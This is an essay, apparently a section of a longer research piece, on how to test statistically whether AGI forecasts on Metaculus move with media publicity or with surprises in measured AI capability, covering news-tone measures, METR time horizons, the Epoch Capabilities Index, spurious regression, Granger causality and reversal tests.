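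Studies of how writing about AI changed after ChatGPT's launch reached different results depending on who was writing and what the researchers measured. Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin (2024), in *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots*, analysed nearly a million tweets by American journalists and found a more positive tone after the launch. Ryazanov and colleagues found more alarm in news articles, with the share containing language about danger rising from 37.7% to 44.8%. In a sample of sentences with such language, AI was the source of the danger in about a third before the launch and about two thirds after it.

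Leading newspapers seem to have covered AI fairly soberly. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reports that the tone in three American dailies was cautious, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes similarly critical coverage in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from 2020 to 2023. Some of the negative tone is unrelated to AI. Piper and Pearman estimated that 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects from the same outlets. A drop in the tone of AI coverage is therefore informative only if the tone of other news didn't drop as well.

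These studies mostly measure whether AI is presented as good or bad, whereas AGI forecasts are about how near it is. An article warning that machines will soon escape human control is pessimistic, but anyone who believes it should expect AGI earlier. A cheerful column about chatbots as harmless toys suggests that AGI is further away. Fast and Horvitz came closest to the measure needed for the regression, because they also had their raters mark specific worries. One was "lack of progress", which was more common in the early years. Another was loss of control, which by 2016 appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles as in the 1980s. Both count as concerns, but the first suggests a later date for AGI and the second an earlier one.

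A more suitable measure would ask of each article whether a reader who believed it should expect AGI earlier or later:

*signed coverage = (articles implying earlier − articles implying later) / all articles published*

If 60 of a month's 10,000 articles imply an earlier date and 180 imply a later one, signed coverage is −1.2%, even though the volume of AI news is high. With this measure, *b* should be positive for hype-driven forecasters in slumps as well as booms. Raters would do better to label paragraphs than whole articles, since *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) notes that a single label can hide conflicting sentiments within an article. Raters also shouldn't know how forecasts moved that month. This is a problem for language models, the cheapest raters, because the training data of a 2026 model may cover what happened after a 2023 article was published.

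### Attention among forecasters

Da and colleagues found that their search data mainly captured the attention of small individual investors, probably the less sophisticated ones. Search data on AI may likewise be a poor measure of attention among Metaculus's AGI forecasters, who are not typical newspaper readers. They can learn about a new model from a technical paper, a forum such as LessWrong or a post on X within hours of its release. If they discuss a new model heavily for a month while national searches stay flat, the regression will miss the publicity that reached them.

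Researchers could measure attention in forecasters' own community using a fixed list of forums, newsletters and X accounts that forecasters follow. The weekly figure would be the share of all posts and comments in those places that are about AGI or new AI models. The list should be based on what forecasters followed at the start of the period, because a list made later would favour accounts that became famous for being excited at the right time. Lewis and colleagues' collection of a million tweets shows that gathering the posts of a defined group is practical on a large scale.

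The count should exclude comments on the forecasting question itself, because people who revise a forecast often explain why, and in those cases the revision causes the attention. It should also exclude posts that mainly discuss other people's forecasts, such as the many reactions to *AI 2027*. Even with these exclusions, a forum thread may contain a careful analysis that gives readers good reason to revise. The warranted part of *b* is probably larger for this measure than for newspaper coverage, so a large coefficient would be weaker evidence of hype. Panels such as LEAP could supplement this measure by asking members each month which AI news they had read.

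Technical papers have become more promotional too. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts words that exaggerate novelty, importance and similar qualities in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their frequency rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024. This could serve as a measure of hype in the research community, but some of the later increase may come from researchers using chatbots to polish their abstracts. The gap between machine learning and other fields in the use of such words widened faster after late 2022, when AI writing assistants became widely available.

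### Investment

According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, and global corporate investment in AI more than doubled that year. This investment may well reflect excitement, but it also pays for chips and data centres, and the computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

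New investment in computing should be a separate variable in the regression, not just part of the publicity measure. A forecaster who in 2025 chose a later date for AGI because chips were short should move it earlier on learning that a huge data centre has secured its funding, even if no newspaper reports the deal and no model has improved yet. The variable should be dated to the announcement, because forecasters can anticipate the effect long before the machines are running.

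Valuations may be a better measure of hype, because they can rise without giving a company money to spend on chips. When early investors sell existing shares in an AI company at twice last year's price, its valuation doubles but it receives no cash, though the higher share price makes it easier to raise money later. Buyers may still know something about the technology, so a forecaster who responds to valuations isn't necessarily responding to hype.

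A company might announce a $50 billion data-centre plan in January, name a partner in March and choose a site in June, with the full $50 billion in the headlines each time. The partner and the site make the plan somewhat more likely to go ahead, but a forecaster who changes their forecast as much in June as in January has counted the same investment twice. Some plans are never built, so researchers can discount each plan by the failure rate of earlier ones, as known on the day of the announcement. They can't just delete the failed plans afterwards, because forecasters didn't know at the time which ones would fail.

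### Detecting hype cycles

In the popular model of a hype cycle, expectations for a new technology rise sharply, collapse and then settle at a realistic level. Researchers could measure hype directly if they could identify these phases in search or news data. *The Rise and Fall of Ideas' Popularity* (2024) looks for common patterns in five years of weekly Google Trends data on 1,000 search terms. But these were the most searched terms in the United States in September 2024, at the end of the period, so the sample probably omits ideas that had become popular and faded before then.

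The GDELT study finds a rough cycle in coverage of ChatGPT, from an early burst when it was new to steadier attention later. A hype cycle would produce this pattern, but coverage of any successful product would also follow it as the novelty wore off.

Peaks are also hard to recognise at the time. According to Ryazanov and colleagues, an earlier study by Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman found that AI reporting had been declining since 2018 and proposed that year as the peak of the hype cycle. But within months of ChatGPT's launch, coverage on the sites that Ryazanov and colleagues followed had risen more than sixfold.

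## Measuring capability, and how much of it was a surprise

The coefficient *c* shows how far forecasts move when AI does better or worse than expected. Estimating it requires two series, one for what AI systems could do in each quarter and one for what forecasters had expected them to do by then.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

Most measures of AI ability start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Models all score near zero on a benchmark that is far too hard for them and near 100% on one that is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on the hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

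In between, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve:

*score = σ(capability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose models improve by one unit every year. In the year they go from four units below the benchmark's difficulty to three units below, the score rises from 2% to 5%. In the year they go from half a unit below to half a unit above, it rises from 38% to 62%. In the year they go from three units above to four units above, it rises from 95% to 98%. A regression on raw scores would count eight times as much progress in the middle year as in either of the other two.

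Converting scores to log odds undoes the curve, but near 0% and 100% a few lucky guesses or faulty questions have a huge effect. The Metaculus record covers six years, and few benchmarks stay in their useful range for that long. AI now scores 94% on FrontierMath, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. In the method that Ho and colleagues describe, each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

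*score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))*

The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

In an invented example where both slopes equal one, models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy benchmark, which puts B one unit above A on the curve. B and a newer model C then score 27% and 50% on a hard benchmark, which puts C one unit above B. C is therefore two units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

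A program starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores determine only relative positions, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would predict the same results. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed WinoGrande's difficulty at zero and its slope at one. The published index rescales the values to make them easier to read. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 on this index, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

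Capability rose steadily, even though the calculation doesn't use release dates and so doesn't force a steady rise. On the paper's original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The obvious objection to a single index is that it combines abilities that can improve separately. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. A forecaster who believes that AGI depends mainly on automating software would have seen no advance in this model, even though it topped the overall index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two then at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

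### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon replaces the arbitrary units with human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits the curve

*p = σ(β × (log h − log t))*

where *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a human *t* hours, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives

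*80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)*

If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. If *β* is 0.6, its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours. The two horizons can therefore grow at different rates, so a researcher has to choose one and keep to it. Neither horizon measures how long the AI works, since models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would.

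Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the first estimates in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Estimates for 2024 vary. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests a doubling every four months, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, got about six months for 2024 and four and a half for 2025. This disagreement is unsurprising, since METR's original estimate of the speed-up was based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

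The faster trend has held since. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

### The top of the task suite

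Like any benchmark, METR's set of tasks has a ceiling. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR expanded the set in January 2026 from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Humans had timed only five of those 31, so METR relied on estimates for the rest. A month later, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* called the new set nearly saturated. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the next model to test this limit. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks were at least 16 hours long, and METR then added a warning to its results page that it could not measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

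Near the ceiling, small choices in the analysis matter a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests many of them on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was twelve hours. Leaving out the few tasks that METR had made public cut the horizon to about seven hours. Separately, counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut it from twelve hours to nine, even though the model had actually failed some of them. The formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few careless failures make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

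An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not affect the regression, because it cancels out when one looks at changes, just as question wording does in forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The error would not cancel out if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

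The November update added much longer tasks, which raise the ceiling on what can be measured, and more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

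### What a doubling means

A regression on the logarithm of the time horizon treats every doubling of the horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the data, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes 3. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

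This could undermine the regression, because the models of the GPT-4 period had horizons in exactly that range. But Nguyen and Fithian also gave each AI an ability score based on which tasks it solved and how difficult those tasks were for the other AIs, without converting anything into human time. Once rescaled, these scores almost match METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. Because METR imposed a straight line, its horizons were in effect ability scores expressed in hours. Equal steps in the published series are therefore roughly equal steps in ability, even where the hours are wrong.

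That holds only up to about 30 hours, the length of the longest task in their data. Nobody knows whether the line continues, bends or flattens beyond that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that very long tasks may differ in kind from shorter ones. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between several people, whereas a year-long software project can usually be split into pieces of a few weeks. If AI agents could split up such projects well, the step from 80-hour tasks to year-long ones would be small.

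Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage about two minutes of real-world coffee-making. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that horizons extrapolated from the ECI, at 80% success, are 33 times OpenAI's own figure for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Naam is right that these charts exaggerate how much ordinary office work AI can take over, but they can still measure change well if tidy and messy tasks progress at roughly the same rate. Naam has evidence that they didn't between June and October 2026, when OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. During those months, someone whose AGI forecast rests on messy work could have been disappointed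 while people who follow benchmarks were impressed.

### Expected progress should not move a forecast

Whichever measure a researcher picks, the regression needs the surprise and not the growth itself. Take a forecaster who thinks that AGI will arrive when the 50% time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. The horizon is now 12 hours. The number of doublings still to go is

*log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4*

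At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months. If the horizon grows on trend, a month later it is 10% longer, at 13.2 hours, and 51 months remain. The predicted date is therefore unchanged, even if newspapers wrote about the improvement every day.

If the forecaster instead learns that the doubling time is four months, the same 7.4 doublings take 30 months and the date moves 22 months earlier, even though no AI system has improved in the meantime. A third possibility is a one-off jump, in which a model arrives one doubling ahead of schedule and the trend then continues as before, which moves the date seven months earlier. A surprise of one doubling can therefore justify a revision of seven months or of nearly two years, depending on whether it is a one-off jump or evidence of a faster trend, and a single coefficient *c* averages over both cases.

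Forecasters also need time to tell which trend is right. After one month, the horizon would be 13.2 hours on the slow trend and 14.3 on the fast one, but METR's error bars are usually about a factor of two in each direction. The two trends take more than nine months to differ by a factor of two. A careful forecaster would therefore spread the 22 months over several revisions, so a surprise this quarter can reasonably affect forecasts made in later quarters.

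Capability can grow quickly without surprising forecasters, as the news that GPT-6 Astra could do a week's work shows. In February 2026, the best time horizon was about 12 hours. Doubling every 3.6 months, it should have reached about 46 hours, more than a 40-hour working week, by September, when GPT-6 Astra was in use. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between those dates, but a forecaster who already believed in the faster trend had almost nothing to learn from the news.

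### Building a surprise series

A surprise series needs forecasts that people recorded before the result. For time horizons, the natural unit is the doubling:

*surprise = log₂(measured horizon) − log₂(horizon expected by that date)*

The best source so far is the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

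The experts forecast a value for the end of December, so the expected value for 8 May has to be interpolated. Growth at a constant rate from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours gives about 1.6 hours on 8 May. The surprise is therefore log₂(3.1 / 1.6), or almost one doubling in under three weeks. The forecast growth rate implies a doubling time of seven months, so the median expert was, in effect, still extrapolating the trend from before 2024.

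The panel's longer-range answers implied even slower growth. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon at 80% success to arrive in 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes only 1.2 doublings, and even the seven-month doubling trend would have got there by September 2027. A surprise series built from the 2030 forecast would show larger surprises than one built from the forecast for 2026, even though both used the same respondents and measurements. Short-range forecasts are safer to use because the respondents had a recent value in front of them.

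A straight line is also a crude estimate of expectations, because records jump when companies release models. It produces small negative surprises between releases and a large positive one on the day of a release. Adding up the surprises within each quarter removes most of this distortion.

When a forecast includes percentiles, a surprise can be measured against the forecaster's own uncertainty. On 14 January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Steady growth toward that forecast would have reached about six hours by early March, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12, again a surprise of about one doubling. If Cotra's uncertainty was bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation for December was 0.84 doublings, so the error after seven weeks was already about as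 large as the one expected for the whole year.

It may also have been noise, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the six hours that Cotra's path implied. Cotra didn't take the figure literally and pointed to the raw results, in which the model solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In a regression, this random error pulls *c* towards zero, so forecasters look less responsive to progress than they are.

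In March, Cotra raised the forecast for December to over 100 hours. Treating that forecast as measured progress in the series would be a mistake, because it is a reaction to the news and may have overshot. GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is 0.7 doublings above the January median and 1.3 doublings below the March forecast. The year isn't over and the task set is different, but whether a surprise is positive or negative can depend on which earlier forecast is used.

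*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the model's time horizon on tasks it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, but they now put it at 15 to 40 minutes. Newspaper readers are unlikely to hear of such a result, which makes it valuable here, because the test depends on cases where progress and publicity do not move together.

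### What forecasters could have known

The regression may use only figures that were public when forecasters revised their forecasts. A single advance can have several dates. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, Todd counts the three-hour mark as reached in April, and METR published its figure on 8 May. If a monthly regression dates the surprise to May, forecasters who tried the model in April would seem to have revised their forecasts before there was any news. Dating it to March would assume everyone knew what only METR and Anthropic knew. Quarterly data help because April and May fall in the same quarter. Otherwise, it is best to enter the release and the published measurement as separate events.

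METR also publishes irregularly. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR skips some models altogether. By early September 2026, it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A quarter in which METR published nothing is missing data, and recording it as zero progress would wrongly suggest that AI had improved less than expected.

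These measures are also revised after publication. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates for the newest models, and some fell by up to 20%. The series now contains the corrected numbers, but forecasters in February had seen the higher ones. The ECI changes more often, because each new score can shift every other model's position. Ho and colleagues warn that the ECI probably overrates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet done well. When better models arrive, the difficulty estimates fall, and capability estimates for earlier models may change too.

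News of progress sometimes comes long after the progress itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported a twofold speed-up at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The acceleration had been going on for a year, but outsiders only learned METR's estimate on 5 November 2026, so the surprise should be dated to that day. They also had to take much of the estimate on trust, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

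The largest gap is at the beginning of the record. Metaculus question 5121 opened in August 2020, but METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and Ho and colleagues published their method in November 2025. Forecasters had neither measure for about 18 of the question's 25 quarters. Ho and colleagues have released their code, so a researcher can rebuild the index for each of those quarters from the scores that were public at the time, then extend the trend in those scores to get an expected value for the next quarter.

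However, people's expectations can differ from an extended trend. In August 2025, GPT-5 reached a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in March gives about 1 hour and 20 minutes, so GPT-5 counts as a positive surprise of 0.7 doublings in a series calculated mechanically from the trend. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the horizon could be eight hours by then, and GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that.

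## Specifying and estimating the regression

Regressing the Metaculus date for AGI on the index of Google searches for AI and the best benchmark scores would give a very close fit, even if neither influenced the forecasts. Since 2020 the date has moved decades earlier while searches and scores have climbed, and any two series that trend over the same six years will be correlated. An unrelated series that also rose, such as the price of coffee, would probably fit well too.

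### Spurious regression

Early users of regression puzzled over correlations like this. *Clive Granger* (Hendry and Teräsvirta, 2013) mentions one between murders in the UK and membership of the Church of England. The statistician Udny Yule explained such correlations in 1926, but economists forgot his explanation and had to rediscover it.

Series without any trend, such as random walks, can have the problem too. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The usual test divides the coefficient by its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The result is considered significant if this ratio, *t*, is above about 2 in either direction. That should happen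 in about 5 of 100 unrelated pairs, but it happened in 77. They calculated that keeping false positives at 5% would require a *t* of 11.2. With five irrelevant random walks as predictors, a test of all five together was significant in 96% of the runs.

The test fails because it treats 50 values as 50 independent observations. A random walk that is high in March will almost certainly still be high in April, so if two series happen to drift the same way for a while, dozens of consecutive observations will agree.

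This error is especially likely with AGI forecasts. If rational revisions are unpredictable, a careful forecaster's probability of AGI by a fixed date behaves much like a random walk. A regression on levels could therefore easily produce a spurious effect of publicity on the forecasts of someone who ignores it.

The remedy is to regress changes on changes. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the test found a relationship in 2% to 10% of runs, about what chance should produce. They also cite a regression of British consumption on spending and the money supply from 1947 to 1962. The two predictors explained 99% of the variation in consumption when the regression used levels and none when it used changes.

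As Hendry and Teräsvirta point out, using changes discards any long-run relationship between the levels. If forecasters drift over two years towards a date that fits the general mood, monthly changes will barely show it. Granger's later work on cointegration provides a test of whether two wandering series have a long-run relationship, but six years with two or three swings is too short a record to distinguish such a relationship from coincidence.

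Using changes also magnifies measurement noise. If random error makes a search index too high in May, the index will seem to rise in May and fall in June. When Granger and Newbold added such noise to their random walks, regressions on changes produced false relationships about twice as often as they should have.

### Lags, units and standard errors

With monthly data, the equation becomes

*f(t) − f(t−1) = a + Σ b_k × P(t−k) + Σ c_k × S(t−k) + e(t), for k = 0 to 4*

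where *f* is the forecast, scored so that a rise means AGI sooner, *P* is the change in publicity and *S* is the capability surprise. The earlier months are there because the combined Metaculus forecast can take over four months to absorb a revision, so the current month and the four before it should catch most of the response. The total effect of publicity, *b*, is the sum of its five coefficients, and *c* is the sum for surprises.

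The two coefficients are in different units, so three months per doubling of coverage can't be compared directly with two months per point on a capability index. If each predictor is divided by its standard deviation, which measures its typical movement, both coefficients measure how far the forecast moves when the predictor changes by a typical amount. But these standardised coefficients depend on the period studied. If a researcher adds two years of intense coverage to the record, the typical change in publicity grows and so does the standardised *b*, even if forecasters react to each article exactly as before.

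Ordinary standard errors are too small when errors persist from month to month, as they will here. The standard correction comes from Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and AutocorrelationConsistent Covariance Matrix*. For a single predictor, multiply its deviation from its average in each month by that month's error, and call the product *z*. Let *g_j* be the covariance between *z* and its own value *j* months earlier. Then

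*standard error² = [g₀ + 2 × Σ (1 − j/(L+1)) × g_j] / (n × v²), for j = 1 to L*

where *n* is the number of months and *v* is the variance of the predictor. The ordinary formula, in its simplest robust form, stops at *g₀*. If errors of the same sign cluster in months of heavy publicity, the later terms are positive and the standard error grows. The estimate of *b* itself doesn't change.

The researcher has to choose *L*, and the usual choice is too small. *HAR Inference* (Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports simulations with 200 observations in which the textbook version of a 5% test gave false positives 11.4% of the time with moderate persistence and 18% with strong persistence. The paper recommends *L* = 1.3√*n*. For 80 months, that gives 12, while the textbook rule gives 4. It also recommends stricter cut-offs for significance, about 2.4 for *t* with 80 months, because the standard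 error is itself a noisy estimate. With both changes, the false-positive rates fell to 7.9% and 10.8%, still above 5%.

### Comparing the predictors

R² is the share of variation in forecast changes that a regression explains. In an invented example, publicity alone explains 20%, capability surprises alone explain 15%, and the joint regression explains 24%. Adding publicity to the surprises-only regression therefore raises R² by 9 percentage points, while adding surprises to the publicity-only regression raises it by 4. The remaining 11 points come from variation that the two predictors share, and no regression can divide them between the two. Anyone who cites the publicity-only regression to say that "hype explains 20% of AGI forecasts" is attributing all 11 shared points to publicity.

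R² also overstates how well an equation predicts, because it is computed on the same months the researcher used to fit the coefficients. A fairer test compares an equation that uses publicity and surprises with one that uses surprises alone. The researcher fits each equation to the first 40 months, uses it to predict the change in the AGI forecast in month 41 from that month's data, refits it with month 41 included, and continues through month 80. Publicity adds predictive information if the equation that includes it makes smaller errors.

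The larger equation has more coefficients to estimate, so it will usually predict slightly worse if publicity is irrelevant, and standard tests of equal accuracy don't allow for that. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) offers a test for cases where one equation contains the other. The AGI record would also supply only about 40 predictions to compare. In simulations for *ForeComp* (2026), a software package for comparing predictions, standard tests found too many false differences even with 75.

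### What Granger causality means

Many researchers would call the next step a test of whether publicity "Granger-causes" forecasts. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, defined one series as causing another if its past helps to predict the other better than all other available information does. In practice, researchers use a few series:

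*Δf(t) = a + Σ d_k × Δf(t−k) + Σ b_k × P(t−k) + Σ c_k × S(t−k) + e(t), for k = 1 to K*

where *Δf* is the forecast change. They then test whether all the *b_k* are zero. This equation includes the forecast's own past and excludes the current month's publicity.

Excluding the current month can hide a strong effect. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) gives the example of rain in a small watershed, which raises the flow of water within hours, so daily data may show no lagged effect. Similarly, if people revise their AGI dates within hours of reading a headline, a monthly Granger test may find no effect of media attention, however strong that effect is.

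A positive result is also easy to misread. Weather forecasts Granger-cause rain, for example, but they don't make it rain. Granger warned that a third series driving both of the others can create false causality. He gave an example in which two series are noisy readings of one hidden cause, and each appears to be the cause when tested separately. Press coverage and benchmark scores could both be noisy readings of how good AI models are. Adding a variable can also reverse the result. According to Hendry and Teräsvirta, Granger was disappointed that most people ran the test on the data they had fitted, when he had meant it as a test of prediction.

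The test has one direct use for AGI forecasts. It can check whether an individual's revisions to their probability of AGI by a fixed date are unpredictable, as rational revisions should be.

### The reversal test

If publicity causes overreaction, forecasters should later reverse part of the revision it caused, whereas a revision caused by real information should last. Ruth, the invented newspaper reader, reversed five of the six years by which the first front-page stories had moved her forecast, or 83%.

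Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025) provide a template in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*. They studied a survey of American economic forecasters whose questionnaire lists the latest official figures, so they knew what public news each person had seen. They split each forecast revision into the part explained by this news and the person's earlier forecast, and the part left unexplained, then tested whether each part predicted the person's eventual forecast error. Nobody can yet calculate errors for AGI dates, but the test can use later revisions instead, because a rational forecaster's later revisions should be just as unpredictable as their errors.

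The main regression splits each forecast change into a publicity part *H* (the *b* terms), a capability part *C* (the *c* terms) and a remainder *R*. The reversal regression is then

*f(t+h) − f(t) = α + λ × H(t) + μ × C(t) + ν × R(t) + error*

If λ is −1, forecasters completely undo publicity-driven revisions within *h* months. If it is zero, the revisions last, and if it is positive, forecasters keep moving in the same direction. Overreaction to publicity implies a negative λ with μ close to zero. When *b* is close to zero, *H* hardly varies, so λ can't be estimated precisely. The test is therefore worth running only if the main regression shows an effect of publicity.

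The choice of *h* matters a great deal. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) traces forecasts of American output after news about the oil supply and finds overreaction only after twelve quarters, which a six-month window would have missed. But longer windows leave very little data, since 80 months contain thirteen separate six-month periods and only two three-year periods. Overlapping windows provide more rows, but most of each row repeats the one before.

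Reversals can also occur without overreaction, most simply because of random noise. If a forecaster's true opinion never changes but each published number includes a fresh random error, a rise tends to be followed by a fall, and regressing each change on the previous one gives a coefficient of −0.5. Such noise is common. In *Quantifying Noise in Survey Expectations*, Juodis and Kučinskas (2023) attribute 10% to 30% of professional forecasters' mean squared error to it. Using only the publicity part of each revision removes noise unrelated to publicity, but not the composition effect. If a famous launch brings newcomers to a forecasting site for a week, the combined forecast rises, then falls back as the regulars' predictions regain their weight.

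Some forecasters also partly reverse their earlier revisions. Bürgi and Ortiz (2022), in *Overreaction Through Expectation Smoothing*, found that when individual economists raised a growth forecast by one point, they lowered it by 0.17 to 0.36 points in the next survey. They attribute this partly to economists keeping their forecast for the year fixed and moving growth between quarters. An AGI forecaster attached to "50% by 2035" could similarly raise the chance for 2028 and lower it for 2032. But revisions to the economists' average forecast were mostly followed by further revisions in the same direction. A reversal test on the combined Metaculus forecast could therefore miss overreaction by individual forecasters.

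Later news can produce what looks like a reversal or hide a real one. A disappointing model released three months after a burst of publicity would give forecasters good reason to push their dates back. In 2026 the later news was mostly better than expected, which could have hidden a reversal that would otherwise have appeared. Adding the surprises from the following *h* months to the regression helps, but only to the extent that the measures capture what forecasters learned.

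### How much data the test needs

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect that really exists. Here the relevant size of effect is the partial correlation *r*, which is the correlation between publicity and forecast changes after removing what the control variables explain from both. A standard approximation for 80% power at the 5% level is

*atanh(r) × √(n − k − 3) = 1.96 + 0.84*

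where *n* is the number of observations, *k* is the number of controls, and atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, makes the sampling error of a correlation roughly bell-shaped. The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%.

Metaculus questions that opened in 2020 have about 80 months of history. With 80 months and one control, *r* must be at least 0.31, so publicity has to explain about a tenth of the variation that capability doesn't explain. With 24 months, *r* must be at least 0.56, so publicity has to explain nearly a third of that variation. Quarterly data since 2020 are barely better, because there are only about 25 quarters. The stricter cut-off of 2.4 raises the minimum *r* for 80 months to about 0.36.

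In the invented example, publicity explained 9 of the 85 percentage points of variance that surprises left unexplained, a partial correlation of 0.33. Surprises explained 4 of the 80 points that publicity left unexplained, a partial correlation of 0.22. With 80 months of data and the usual significance cut-off, the test would probably detect the effect of publicity but would detect that of surprises only about half the time. A researcher could easily report that publicity matters and progress doesn't, even though forecasters were responding to both.

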